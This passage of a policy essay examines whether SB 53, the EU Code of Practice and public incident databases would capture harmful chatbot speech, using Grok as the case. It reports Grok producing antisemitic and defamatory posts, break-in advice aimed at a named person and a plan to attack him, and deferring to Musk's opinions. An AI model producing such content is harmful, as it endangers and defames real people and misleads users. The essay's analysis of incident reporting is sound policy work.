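SB 53 would not have required a report even if someone had used Grok's break-in advice to kill Stancil. One death is far below the threshold of 50, and a bot that answers a user's question has not escaped its developer's control. The 24-hour rule wouldn't have applied either, because it covers only events that qualify as critical safety incidents. Under the Code of Practice, a company would have ten days to report a death that its model indirectly caused, although it could argue that a killing in Minnesota did not concern the AI Office.

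California's threshold counts injuries and property damage, and defamation causes neither. The harm must also be large and come from a single incident. Grok can insult or defame a thousand people in separate replies, but no single reply would matter much to an emergency agency that coordinates the response to wildfires. Legislators chose these limits deliberately because they wanted the law to apply to a few developers and rare disasters.

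The European Code takes a similar approach. Its signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. "Illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content" appears only among the examples for companies to consider when looking for further risks. To count as systemic, a risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hateful posts hardly seem to meet that condition, since Tay was producing them in 2016.

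This affects risk assessment more than reporting. The Code's reporting commitment isn't limited to the four risks, so a company could reasonably decide that hate speech is not a systemic risk of its model and still have to report an outbreak of it. How the AI Office would handle such a report isn't publicly known.

### What the public databases record

Because the legal duties cover so little, most of what the public can look up about these incidents is in two voluntary collections. Human editors at the AI Incident Database group press reports and submissions from the public into numbered incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news automatically and uses AI to summarise and classify it.

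The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor recorded the insult to Keller-Sutter differently. The database's *Incident 1437* names its editor, links to five press reports and says Grok "allegedly" produced the abuse. It lists both xAI and the user as deployers, which is reasonable because nobody has settled who is responsible. The monitor's entry, *Swiss Finance Minister Files Criminal Complaint Over Grok AI-Generated Abuse*, calls the remarks defamatory without qualification, although prosecutors in Bern had not reached a decision.

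Human editing doesn't remove every error. Software assigned some of the database's labels, and it marked the Swiss incident as caused by an AI with intent, which no court has come close to finding. Software also suggests similar incidents. For the abuse of a finance minister, it suggested a case of biased images, a student's facial recognition app and "Bad AI-Written Christmas Carols" from 2017, but not Grok's posts about Stancil.

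The monitor is less consistent about what counts as one event. It has two entries for the posts of March 2026. OECD's *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies* describes the posts, and OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* describes the company's response. Conversely, OECD's *Grok 4 AI Criticized for Biased and Harmful Outputs* combines the antisemitic posts of July 2025 with Grok 4's tendency to consult Musk's opinions and news of Baby Grok, a planned chatbot for children. The monitor's dates can also mislead, as the OECD entry on the Hamburg order is about six months late.

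A researcher who counted the monitor's entries would therefore count one event twice and several events as one. The collections are useful for finding press coverage, and readers can check each summary by following the entry's links. But the collections can't show whether harmful statements by chatbots are becoming more or less common. Both also depend on someone making an incident public, and neither organisation can require a company to hand over its logs.

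### Whether companies should have to report harmful speech

Mandatory reports could supply some of the missing information. Outsiders couldn't check xAI's account of the antisemitic posts, but in the root-cause analysis the Code calls for, xAI would have submitted that account to a regulator with the power to demand documents. A report could also have recorded how many violent posts Grok made about Stancil before X deleted them.

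The most obvious drawback is the number of reports. A regulator that received a separate report on each of Grok's estimated 280 toxic replies a day, most of them probably just swearing, would soon stop reading them. The Code already partly solves this by letting a company combine similar incidents that occur within the reporting period.

Vague thresholds are harder to fix. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), a version of the same legal analysis that stresses the word "any", lists assessing the threshold uniformly as a key difficulty. This is even harder for speech. A company can usually find out within 15 days whether someone died, but it may not be able to find out whether an accusation is true, and courts can take years to decide whether an insult is unlawful. A cautious company would report too much, while one that disliked regulators would report almost nothing and defend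 its interpretation later.

The most serious objection is the danger to lawful speech. The Code's root-cause analysis includes the inputs that led to the harm, which for a chatbot means users' prompts. If every vulgar joke about a minister were reportable, companies would send the government descriptions of what people had asked for, without a complaint from the minister or an order from a judge. Turkey's use of its insult laws shows what some governments might do with those descriptions. Companies would also be tempted to block political jokes, as they would under strict liability.

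In the United States, a duty to report a chatbot's hateful statements would also invite a First Amendment challenge, probably from X Corp. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this. It could require a company to file a report when it shuts down a bot's replies because of what the bot is saying, or when it learns that the bot has published a plan to attack a real, named person. Both tests are fairly easy to apply, and neither depends on anyone's political views. They would have covered the antisemitic posts and the posts about Stancil, but not the roasts or the Campact statement, for which a complaint, a correction and, if necessary, a lawsuit are better remedies.

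Under the shutdown test, a company could avoid reporting by leaving a misbehaving bot online. Requiring a report when the company removes a large number of the bot's posts would reduce the incentive to do so, but not eliminate it. These reports would mainly help regulators. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law and the AI Act makes them confidential, so the people a chatbot had harmed would not normally see them.
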